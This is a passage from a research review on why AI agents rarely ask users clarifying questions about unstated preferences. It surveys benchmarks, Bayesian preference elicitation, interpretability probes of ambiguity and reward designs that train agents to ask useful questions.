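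Unachievable and triggered preferences were generally the hardest, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In shopping, Claude did as well on unachievable preferences as on ordinary unstated ones. In travel, Claude and DeepSeek did slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones. An agent can satisfy a triggered preference without hearing of it, and this is easier in travel, where each booking has only about 14 options and only one fits everything. If the agent finds that option for other reasons, it gets credit for the triggered preference too. Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent that fails to meet one still earns partial credit.

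Part of the difficulty also comes from the simulated user. In checks, it revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where it should have. This flaw is too small to explain a score of 0.23. However, the shopping figure is based on few cases, since the 100 tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences.

### Making the agent decide at every step

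*ACCORD* also tests a prompt that makes the agent declare, before each action, whether it is uncertain about a preference that affects its next decision. If it declares uncertainty, it must use that step to write to the user instead of searching or booking; otherwise it must act and can't write to the user.

The new prompt made almost no difference for the stronger models. Claude's overall score, which counts unfinished tasks as zero, went from 0.711 to 0.715 in shopping and from 0.810 to 0.816 in travel. GPT-5.1 gained slightly in shopping and lost slightly in travel. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. DeepSeek finished every travel task with the ordinary prompt but only 57% with the new one, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96% to 23%.

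The paper attributes the lack of improvement to unchanged behaviour, but Claude's behaviour did change. In completed travel tasks, Claude sent an average of 7.5 messages with the new prompt and 4.5 without it, yet its booking scores for all four kinds of preference changed by at most a hundredth.

An instruction to ask worked so well for books and so badly here partly because the book agents learned from their instructions that unstated requirements might exist. The uncertainty prompt leaves the agent to discover this for itself, and in the phone tasks of Ning and colleagues, agents struggled most to recognize what only the user could supply. The agents could also uncover every preference in the book tasks by asking.

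### When there is nothing yet to ask for

In *ACCORD*, asking "Do you have any other preferences?" can't bring out a triggered preference, because a rule makes the simulated user deflect general questions. The rule reflects a way that real people can form preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates decides to get them when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. If the agent had asked earlier whether the runner wanted any particular shoe features, the runner would have honestly said no, because the preference didn't exist yet.

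This makes the scoring a little strange, because an agent that never mentions the plates loses a point even though the runner never forms the preference and may be happy with the shoes. The score makes sense only if we think the runner would have been better off knowing about the plates. That is plausible for plates, but less so for a pack of exactly 19 servings.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics to say what an agent should do in such cases. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked. For others, such as the cut of a sweater, they may need to see examples first. Other features need to be explained, because someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say how much of it they want.

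In one study, 25 people shopped for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so these figures don't show that people would have stuck to what they wrote. People also needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of them.

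Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who form preferences in these ways. Each shopper's target is a particular item of clothing, film or book, and the agent has up to five turns before it recommends five items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When the model had to learn them through conversation, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. No model volunteered explanations of technical features, although the instructions summarized the theory.

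The simulated shoppers may be harder to help than real ones. The researchers used purchase records to infer which features each shopper could answer questions about, based on how strongly the shopper's past choices departed from what the catalogue offered. As a result, every simulated book shopper needed an explanation before having a preference about the author, and every simulated clothes shopper needed one before caring whether an item was vegan. Many real people could answer both questions without one.

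An agent can also help users discover what they want by giving them something concrete to react to. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who wants an essay with "a unique tone" but can't describe that tone. The user realizes that the essay should be restrained but personally revealing only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. Kim and colleagues instructed two small models to help simulated users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score for preferences discovered in drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

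An agent that shows people options has some influence over what they end up wanting, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged new cases much as other people did. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and GPT-4 wasn't being used to sell anything.

In the hardest version of the book task, the reader refuses to state at least one requirement, so the agent has to infer it from which proposed books the reader accepts or rejects. Success fell to 28.3%. Most failures came from agents that recommended a book without first proposing it. In one run, the reader wanted science fiction for young adults published by 2001 but wouldn't say more about the genre. DeepSeek ran 93 searches, proposed *I, Robot*, received a rejection and then recommended *Fahrenheit 451* without proposing it first.

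A simple program shows how much an agent can learn from rejections. It lists the requirements the reader might be hiding, crosses out any that a rejected book satisfies, and proposes the book that fits the most remaining requirements. It solved 129 of 135 such tasks, usually with about three proposals. The program had an advantage because its rules spelled out what a refusal or a rejection meant, while the agents' standard instructions did not. But when Narasimhan and Narasimhan told the agents to propose a book before recommending it, the agents only matched another program that proposes popular books until the reader accepts one.

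### Starting from what other people want

An agent can use patterns in other people's preferences to learn about a new person. If people who like quiet restaurants also tend to like small ones, an agent that asks about noise also learns something about size. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such patterns to choose questions for users the system has no data on. In the tests, the user wants help with a problem, for example in mathematics, and has hidden preferences about the style of the answer, such as how formal or detailed it should be. The method considers 15 possible criteria for each problem and can ask about five. Most users care about only two to four, so random questions would often be about criteria that don't matter to them.

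Before meeting the new user, the method learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. In the version that is easiest to follow, it sorts people into types. The share of each type in the population is the prior, the probability that a new user belongs to that type before they have said anything. After each answer, the method updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

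$$P(z \mid H_t) \propto P(v_t \mid a_t, z)\,P(z \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ is the user's type, $a_t$ is the criterion the method asked about on turn $t$, $v_t$ is the answer, and $H_t$ is everything the user has said up to that point. The symbol $\propto$ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. Among casual users, 90% want a conversational tone and 10% want formal definitions. Among formal users, 20% want a conversational tone and 80% want formal definitions. Within each group, the two preferences are independent. A new user says no to a conversational tone. Since 10% of casual users and 80% of formal users would say this, the probability that this user is formal rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. The probability that they want formal definitions rises from 45% to about 72%, even though nobody has asked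 about definitions.

To choose a question, one version of the method picks the criterion with the highest information gain about the user's type:

$$I = H[z \mid H_t] - E\big[H[z \mid H_t, v]\big]$$

$H[\,\cdot\,]$ is entropy, and $E$ averages over the possible answers $v$. In the example, the question about tone has an expected gain of about 0.4 bits. Suppose half the users of each type like diagrams. The answer to a question about diagrams is then as unpredictable as possible, but it reveals nothing about the user's type, so the expected gain is 0 bits. Even a high information gain doesn't guarantee a high value of information.

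In one of the paper's examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. The method asks both about a conversational tone. One user wants it very much, so the method next asks about humour and then about real-world examples. The other strongly dislikes it, so the method next asks about formal definitions and a structured format. Within five questions, it finds all three of each user's preferences. A questioner trained by trial and error asked both users the same five questions and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

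Bose and colleagues score the final answers on a scale where 0 is an answer written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is one written with full knowledge of them.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B told to ask informative questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
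| Bayesian method, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The Bayesian method beat the prompted questioner by about 50 to 60 points, but most of that lead came from its data about other users. Assuming that the user has average preferences scored between 72 and 82 with no questions, and the five questions added only four to six points. The prompted model had no data about other users, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the Bayesian method's questions were. In a fairer test that kept the population data, random questions closed 21% of the gap between average preferences and full knowledge. Well-chosen questions closed 24%, which saved about one question per user.

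The users came from *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark that tested 21 models on discovering preferences through conversation. According to Bose and colleagues, 29% of the attempts there produced a response that suited the user less well than a generic one. Language models wrote the users' personalities and preferences, so the patterns the Bayesian method relies on may be tidier than those among real people.

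The method also needs complete profiles from many earlier users, which a new service won't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo and Li, 2026) instead uses a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour, and then corrects the estimate as the user makes choices. In seven datasets of people's choices, the model's estimate raised accuracy before the first choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over a prior with no information. The estimate was worth about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people.

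An estimate like this could give Dana's agent a sensible first guess about how far she would drive for better food. Her mother's trouble with stairs is harder to discover, because an agent using Bose and colleagues' method can ask only about criteria on its list, and the method isn't meant to help people form preferences they haven't considered. If access isn't on the list, the agent is more likely to learn about the stairs by describing a second-floor restaurant to Dana.

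## Why agents ask less than they could

When Ning and colleagues made a phone agent list what it couldn't determine from its owner's records, the share of missing details it asked about rose from 26% to 85%. The agent could evidently have asked about most of them before. Agents might ask less than they could for any of six reasons. Several could apply at once, but they imply different predictions and remedies.

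### Ratings of single replies

Developers usually train chat models by having raters compare two replies to the same message, then making the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. Suppose Dana asks for help finding a restaurant. One reply is the question "Which evening, and for how many?" and the other is a list of five good restaurants. The rater may prefer the list because it looks helpful, even though it may be no use to Dana. The question becomes useful only after she answers it, which the rater never sees.

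Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculated that this practice is why LLMs rarely ask clarifying questions, but they didn't measure how raters judge such questions.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had already tested part of it in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took conversations in which one person acted as an emotional supporter, a language teacher or a charity fundraiser. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. The table gives the share of messages that asked what the other person meant and the share that asked for further information.

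| Role | Clarifying: people | Clarifying: GPT-3.5 | Follow-up: people | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Teacher | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Fundraiser | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it at ten points in each of two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers, which did not change how closely the timing of its questions matched people's. The match got steadily worse during the second stage, preference training. The preference data is consistent with this, since 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

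This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it is weaker than it seems. After preference training, the model's clarifying questions were less well placed but no rarer. They rose from 0.47% of its messages to 0.93%, though both figures are so low that the rise may be due to chance. The count of questions in the data includes remarks like "Shall I go on?", and the ratings came from a language model, not people.

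Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the ratings to depend on the answers that follow a clarifying question. Simulated users who mean different things by the same question each reply to the model's clarifying question. The model then answers each user, and the clarifying question gets credit for every user who receives the right answer. If asking and answering directly score equally, the method favors answering directly. Judging by the average number of turns, Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 12% of questions after learning from examples alone and 56% after further training on these ratings.

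They also compared the two kinds of rating, using models that always asked a question. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Llama 3's answers scored 31.5 before any preference training, 30.9 after training with a reward model built from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and 36.5 after training on outcomes. For Llama 2, training on single-reply ratings helped a little, but training on outcomes again helped more. Single-reply ratings are therefore a poor way to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. The comparison can't show whether these ratings favour answers over questions, because every candidate was a question.

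*RewardExplainer* (2026), a later study, bears on that only indirectly. It looks for patterns in what reward models favour, and one pattern it finds is a preference for replies that answer plainly and at once, without digressions. A clarifying question such as "Which evening?" doesn't answer at once, but it is hardly a digression, so it's unclear whether this preference would count against it.

In the missing experiment, raters would compare pairs of responses, one a clarifying question and the other a direct answer. Half the raters would judge each pair on sight, and half would first see how both conversations turned out. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set of ratings. If this explanation is right, the copy trained on first impressions should ask fewer questions than the other copy, and fewer than it did before training.

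### Practice tasks that leave nothing to ask

Agents also learn by attempting tasks that a program can grade, such as repairing code until it passes a test. The instructions are normally complete, because otherwise the program couldn't grade the result. Often no user is there to reply, so a question wastes a step or ends the attempt. Agents could therefore learn to stop asking questions even if every human rater liked them.

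If so, agents should ask least in the kinds of work that programs can grade most easily. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less often about code than about other work, which fits this prediction. But GPT-5.2 asked in most of the same coding runs, and OpenAI presumably also trains its models on code graded by programs.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) come closest to a direct test in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They recorded how often versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked for clarification. Their main dataset contains questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for an amount when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019.

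| Version | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Then trained by trial and error, with rewards for asking well | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The middle row is surprising because the example conversations included clarifying questions. But only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so a model that imitates the usual response will answer without asking for clarification.

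The trial-and-error stage provided a simulated user who replied, and rewarded the model for correct final answers. When Li, Wu and Meng removed the separate reward for asking at the right time, the model asked for clarification on far fewer ambiguous questions. According to the explanation, the replies and the reward for correct answers should have been enough, since asking helped the model earn that reward. But trial and error can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that almost never asks has little chance to discover that asking helps. Adding a user to the practice tasks may therefore not be enough to restore the habit.

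*Abstain-R1* (2026) also shows how strongly rewards affect whether a model answers or declines. It trains a model to decline questions that can't be answered and to follow up with a clarification. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model handled the unanswerable ones best, but it also declined many answerable ones, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. This fits both the first and second explanations, because under both, agents ask as much as their training has rewarded.

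To separate them, researchers could train four copies of an agent with automatic grading and no preference ratings. Each copy would get a different combination of complete or incomplete instructions and an available or unavailable user. Only the copy with incomplete instructions and an available user should learn to ask, and researchers would then test whether it also asks on a new kind of task. Outsiders can't tell how closely any of these four setups resembles the training of a leading model, because developers don't publish their practice tasks.

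### Filling the gap without noticing it

Perhaps the agent fills the gap with what a typical person would want, such as a table for two at seven, and carries on as if Dana had said it. In that case, the agent never treats the party size as unknown, so it has no question to hold back.

Models can often recognize that a question is ambiguous when told to check, yet they rarely ask for clarification before answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to any of several films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they did so over 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous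 questions.

The title overstates the models' knowledge. Without reference passages, several of them also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so their flagging of ambiguous questions is weak evidence that they can tell the two apart. The models are also older, none later than GPT-4.1, and the ordinary prompt was a request for an answer.

Reference passages improved the models' answers but made them ask even less, and didn't help them recognize ambiguous questions. Similarly, a longer log didn't help the phone agents notice which information only the owner could supply.

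*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish ambiguous questions from clarified versions of them. The probe was right 91% to 97% of the time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The signal of ambiguity was already strong in the first few layers, before the model had written anything, and most of it came from one to three neurons.

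A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity of those few neurons while the models read ambiguous questions they had previously answered. Llama 3.1 then refused or asked for clarification on 52% of the questions in one dataset, Mistral on 18% and Gemma on 13%. Reversing the change made models answer questions they had not answered before.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The clear questions were the ambiguous ones with details added, such as "in Russia" after "Who was the president in 1989?", so the probe may partly detect length or the presence of a place name. It did classify most of a separate set of trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions also tend to contain a lot of detail. The researchers also decided how to alter the neurons by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had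 not answered, so the change may have made the models more likely to refuse without making them respond to the ambiguity.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar gap in medical triage. A probe of a small Qwen model had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, while the model's written replies caught only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 points, but a ranking probability and a detection rate measure different things. The model clearly contained information that its replies didn't reflect, but the 53-point gap doesn't measure how much.

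*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) suggests one possible reason why a signal that appears so early has so little effect on the reply. Some methods test for ambiguity by having a model rephrase a question several times and checking whether the answers differ. But the model has to interpret the question to rephrase it, and it tends to settle on one meaning, so the new version is no longer ambiguous. If ordinary answering works the same way, the model may have resolved the ambiguity before choosing whether to ask or answer.

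Ambiguous wording is at least visible in the request. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts it with underspecification, where the wording may be clear but a necessary fact is missing, and a model can silently assume that fact instead of asking. Dana's party size is closer to underspecification, so the results on factual questions may not apply to it.

Agents seem to ask more when the gap in a request is more visible. In the computer tasks of Huang and colleagues, agents asked more when a request had no goal than when its goal was vague. They succeeded less often when the goal was missing, but if every question had been fully answered, their success rate would have been five points higher on those tasks than on the ones with vague goals. Wen and colleagues found that research agents usually gave no sign of noticing what a request left out. This is evidence against the idea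 that agents notice gaps and deliberately keep quiet, but only to the extent that their written output reveals what they noticed.

### Separating a wrong belief from a failure to act on it

An agent that books seven o'clock may be wrongly confident that Dana wants seven, or it may be unsure and book anyway. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, offer a way to tell these apart. They estimate what an agent believes and what it values, and then split the expected regret of its action into two parts:

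$$R = \max_a E[U(a,s)] - E[U(a_t,s)]$$

$$I = E[\max_a U(a,s)] - \max_a E[U(a,s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $a_t$ is the action the agent took, $U$ is the value of the result, and $E$ averages over the agent's beliefs about $s$. $R$ is the belief-action gap, which is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. $I$ is what it would gain by learning $s$ before choosing.

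Okcu and colleagues tested this in a grid world, a small maze drawn in text, where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole maze, and there was nobody to ask. But the method extends easily to Dana's booking if asking counts as an action. As before, a correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −5, and asking first is worth 9.

| Agent's probability for seven o'clock | Value of booking seven | Value of asking | Gap if it books seven |
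|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9.25 | 9 | 0 |

Both agents make the same booking without asking Dana. The first has a gap of 5 because it is unsure but fails to act on its uncertainty. The second has no gap because its only fault is overconfidence. It has almost no doubts, so teaching it to act on them wouldn't help.

In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. Reasoning didn't seem to give the model a clearer picture of the maze, and its estimated beliefs about its position became less precise. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Of 682 points where the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning, only 14 also had a change in any of its reports about the maze from right to wrong or the reverse.

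These estimates are rough, however. After the model had reasoned, the probe identified its exact position in only 13% of test states. The estimated values predicted 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of the model's values rather than better use of its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues say that their measures don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

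Applying the method to questions would raise a further problem, because Okcu and colleagues infer values from behaviour, and an agent that never asks looks just like one that gives very high weight to avoiding questions. The gap would then disappear from the results even if the agent was very unsure. Researchers would have to estimate that weight from other evidence, such as the choices the agent makes when someone has already pointed out what is missing.

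*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler way to measure an agent's beliefs. At each step, the agent gives separate numbers for how incomplete the request is and how likely its next action is to make progress. An agent may be sure that a booking will go through but unsure that Dana wants it. Asking how incomplete the request is could make the agent notice a gap, so an experimenter should ask a separate copy of the agent at the same point in the task. If the copy reports that the party size is missing while the original books for two, the agent could recognize the gap but didn't act on it. If the copy reports nothing missing, the agent failed to recognize the gap in the first place.

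### Weak planning or no model of the other mind

An agent that plans poorly over several turns might undervalue questions because their benefits come only later. An agent without a causal model of the other person might also fail to see what an answer would change. Both ideas come from work on MindGames, where o3 argued well when it could see the target's mental states and badly when it had to find them out.

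Neither idea explains the restaurant booking. Dana's agent needs to ask only one question, and the answer goes into a box on the booking form. In the book recommendation task, a single instruction to ask about unstated requirements raised success to over 93%, which couldn't have happened if the agents had been unable to plan the questions. Models also failed to collect plain medical facts, which they could have done without understanding anybody's mind.

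Models that reason at length aren't necessarily better at clarifying, which suggests that planning isn't the obstacle. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compares models on ambiguous factual questions, with rewards for reaching the user's meaning and penalties for inefficient conversations. It finds that models can do well without an explicit reasoning mode, and that accurate models don't always have a good policy for clarifying. Llama 4 Scout, for example, usually worked out what the user meant, but took so many turns that it lost much of the reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that giving GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort didn't lead it to ask more.

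The explanation fits better where one answer determines the next question, or where telling someone too much can't be undone. In two such cases, one more question wouldn't have been enough. In MindGames, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game but disclosed facts before it knew which ones would help. In shopping conversations, agents had the most trouble with preferences that came up only after the agent had described a suitable product.

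A game with a two-by-two design could separate problems with planning from problems with understanding minds. The hidden information would be either what a person values or how a machine is set, with the same number of possibilities and the same wording wherever possible. In half the games, one question would be enough to choose well. In the other half, as in Boutilier's example of the six outcomes, the first question would be worthless without a second. An agent that plans poorly should do worse in the two-question games, whether it is asking about a person or a machine. An agent that lacks a model of other minds should do worse with the person, even when it needs only one question. The version of MindGames about a scientist and a screening system isn't quite this test, because it changed the vocabulary but kept a target with knowledge and preferences.

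### Restraint by design

Agents may ask less than they could partly because developers want them to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". If a request is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, while "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate".

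OpenAI wants agents to be more cautious because their mistakes can be hard to undo. For example, if the user may have made a mistake, an agent should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. In OpenAI's example of booking a business trip to London, the agent first sends a single message listing its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 spending limit, and asks whether they are right. But OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask about everything, because users who constantly have to confirm trivial actions may start to approve every request automatically.

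This guidance would explain why an agent doesn't ask which font to use, but not why it makes assumptions without saying so. An agent that followed it would tell Dana that it had assumed two people, or check with her before paying a deposit. As a research agent, GPT-5.4 usually neither stated an assumption nor asked. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, so the guidance is better evidence of what the company intends than of why its models behave as they do.

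Differences between developers don't fit the explanation well either. In tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model, although OpenAI discourages trivial questions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but Claude Opus 5 missed more than half of what it needed to ask on the phone.

OpenAI describes its assumption about the average user as a default that must never override a user's instructions. If this default is why agents hold back questions, they should ask when told to. Ning and colleagues came close to testing this when they told every phone agent to message the owner instead of guessing about details that mattered. All of the agents still asked too little. To find out whether the advice about average users makes agents ask less, a developer could train one copy of a model with it and one without, then compare how often each asks about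 details that matter and details that don't.

### What the test makes easy

Finally, the tests themselves may produce the low rates of asking. The unhelpful bot in MindGames made o3 look unpersuasive, but it doesn't explain why o3 seldom asked, since o3 asked even less when people took the bot's place.

The way an agent reaches its user probably matters more. In *ACCORD*, the agent is already in conversation with the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 80% of unstated preferences in shopping and 88% in travel. The paper concludes that leading models can handle plain underspecification in dialogue. In iPrefBench, the agent mostly taps through apps, and messaging the owner is one of many commands. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 asked for only 26% of what it needed there and got 42% of those choices right. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a precise comparison, but a newer model is unlikely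 to have simply become so much worse at asking.

Tests by Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. The same five models asked far more often in one harness than in the other three, so the models' training can't explain the difference.

Scoring can also discourage questions, if agents learn from the scores or if researchers use them to choose between models. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for every irrelevant question would favour models that assume. It therefore divides the penalty by

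$$\kappa^{|P| - r(t)}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of preferences that matter, $r(t)$ is the number revealed by turn $t$, and $\kappa$ is between 2 and 3, roughly the number of ways to read each unclear point. With three preferences and $\kappa = 2$, an irrelevant question carries an eighth of the full penalty at the start, half after two preferences have been revealed, and all of it after the third. The smaller early penalty is sensible because an agent that knows little can't be expected to tell which questions are relevant.

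To measure the effect of the interface, researchers could run the same phone tasks twice, once as they are and once with a chat with the owner kept open beside the app, but with no added instruction to ask. If the agent asked far more in the second version, the prominence of the chat would explain much of the low rates. The low rates would still be realistic, because Dana's phone is also full of buttons that let an agent finish a booking without talking to her.

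### Which explanation fits where

The evidence suggests that agents working through apps ask less than they could because they don't notice what information is missing and because the way to ask is easy to overlook. When prompted to list what was missing, they asked far more often without any retraining, whereas they had still asked rarely when simply told not to guess. Deliberate restraint explains little beyond why they don't ask trivial questions.

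Preference training is a plausible reason that chat models answer factual questions without asking for clarification, and the probes suggest that the models have some information about ambiguity that they could use. The prompts also asked for answers, which may account for much of the effect. Practice on fully specified tasks could partly explain why coding agents ask so few questions, though nobody outside the companies can easily check. Weak planning is consistent with the results from MindGames and from long conversations about preferences, where agents do ask, but too late or about the wrong things.

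Many of these agents lack the disposition to ask, in that they can ask good questions and use the answers but seldom ask unless something prompts them. In the terms of Perkins and colleagues, the phone agents that silently used defaults lacked sensitivity to the occasion, while those that wrote "should I ask?" and then guessed lacked the inclination. MindGames is different because choosing what to ask and when to stop takes skill, and o3 may not have had enough of it.

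How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions depended on the kind of work and on what Pu and colleagues told it about the user. Its disposition to ask was therefore not fixed, and any claim about an agent's disposition to ask has to name the task, the harness and what the agent knew about its user.

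## Prompting and training agents to ask

The simplest way to get an agent to ask more questions is to tell it to, but the results are mixed. In MindGames, a hint made o1-preview ask more without winning more, whereas a menu that listed asking as an option on every turn helped a great deal. Phone agents asked about most of the missing details when they had to list them first, but they also sent their users many useless questions. One added instruction nearly solved the book recommendation task, while *ACCORD*'s rule that an uncertain agent must write to the user helped little or did harm.

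Li, Wu and Meng, who developed a training method called CIGAsk, report that prompted models either ask about every query or ask vaguely. The model that always asked did so because its template required it to ask before answering. On questions about financial tables, its answers scored 0.18 for word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The same model scored 0.31 when it answered immediately and 0.48 when its prompt let it choose whether to ask.

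One of their examples shows what they mean by a vague question. A simulated user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that the company can set against later profits), meaning the figure for 2019. The prompted model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the right figure. But the simulated user had instructions to push back against vague questions, and a real accountant might well have mentioned the year.

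Prompting a model to ask questions can also waste people's time. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 201 people write documents with one of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: unchanged, prompted to ask follow-up questions, or trained to collaborate. Their figures imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted version than with the unchanged one. One participant complained that the prompted version asked the same questions over and over.

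### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

Researchers can train agents by scoring their questions after the user has replied, rather than relying on raters' first impressions. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with simulated replies.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for training a model to ask users about their preferences. It pairs an everyday request, such as one for a pasta recipe, with a simulated user. GPT-4 is given the user's tastes and writes an ideal answer. The model being trained isn't given them and holds ten short conversations with the user. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the original model most likely to produce the ideal answer, then train the model on its questions in that conversation and its own final reply.

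After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. But much of this gain seems to have come from using the user's replies better rather than asking better questions. When the original model wrote both final answers, the one based on the trained model's conversation won at most 57% of the time.

Wu and colleagues instead simulate a few turns after each candidate reply. They reward the reply for how well the conversation turns out and how engaging a judge model finds it, and subtract a penalty for length. On simulated tasks, the gains were small in absolute terms. For example, the trained model solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, while the prompted model solved 12.5%.

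Longer conversations make it harder to tell which question helped. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, turned eight tasks involving a user into practice environments, including the travel planning from their earlier UserBench. In one of the games, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. A good question narrows the possibilities, but only the correct guess scores a point. When the researchers credited each turn only with the points it earned directly, training collapsed. The best results came from crediting all turns in a conversation equally and scoring the whole conversation as

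$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward earned on turn $j$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, a point on the third turn counts as 0.64. The agent therefore has a reason to ask helpful questions but to keep them to a few turns.

### Counting the user's effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalize agents for questions that are a nuisance to answer, even if the answers would improve the result. Their method, PPP, gives an agent a vague version of a coding or research task and gives a simulated user the precise version. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions can be answered from the precise version. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read code or documentation.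 A further reward depends on whether the agent follows the user's preferences for the conversation, such as receiving questions only at the start.

The table shows results for the coding task, in which the agent had to find the functions that needed changing. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Functions found | Conversations needing little effort | User's wishes respected |
|---|---|---|---|
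| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Rewarded for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All rewards except the one for effort | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

An agent rewarded only for the task found the functions just as well but took less account of the user's wishes. The extra rewards mainly changed how the agent asked. With all of them, it asked in every conversation that began with a vague coding request, up from half, and it still asked in few of those that began with a precise one.

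### Credit for each question

CIGAsk scores what the agent asks separately from whether it should have asked. In the trial-and-error stage, the agent attempts each query five times with a simulated user, and training reinforces the attempts that score higher than the others.

The credit for a question depends on how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer changes, to predict the correct answer:

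$$IG_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

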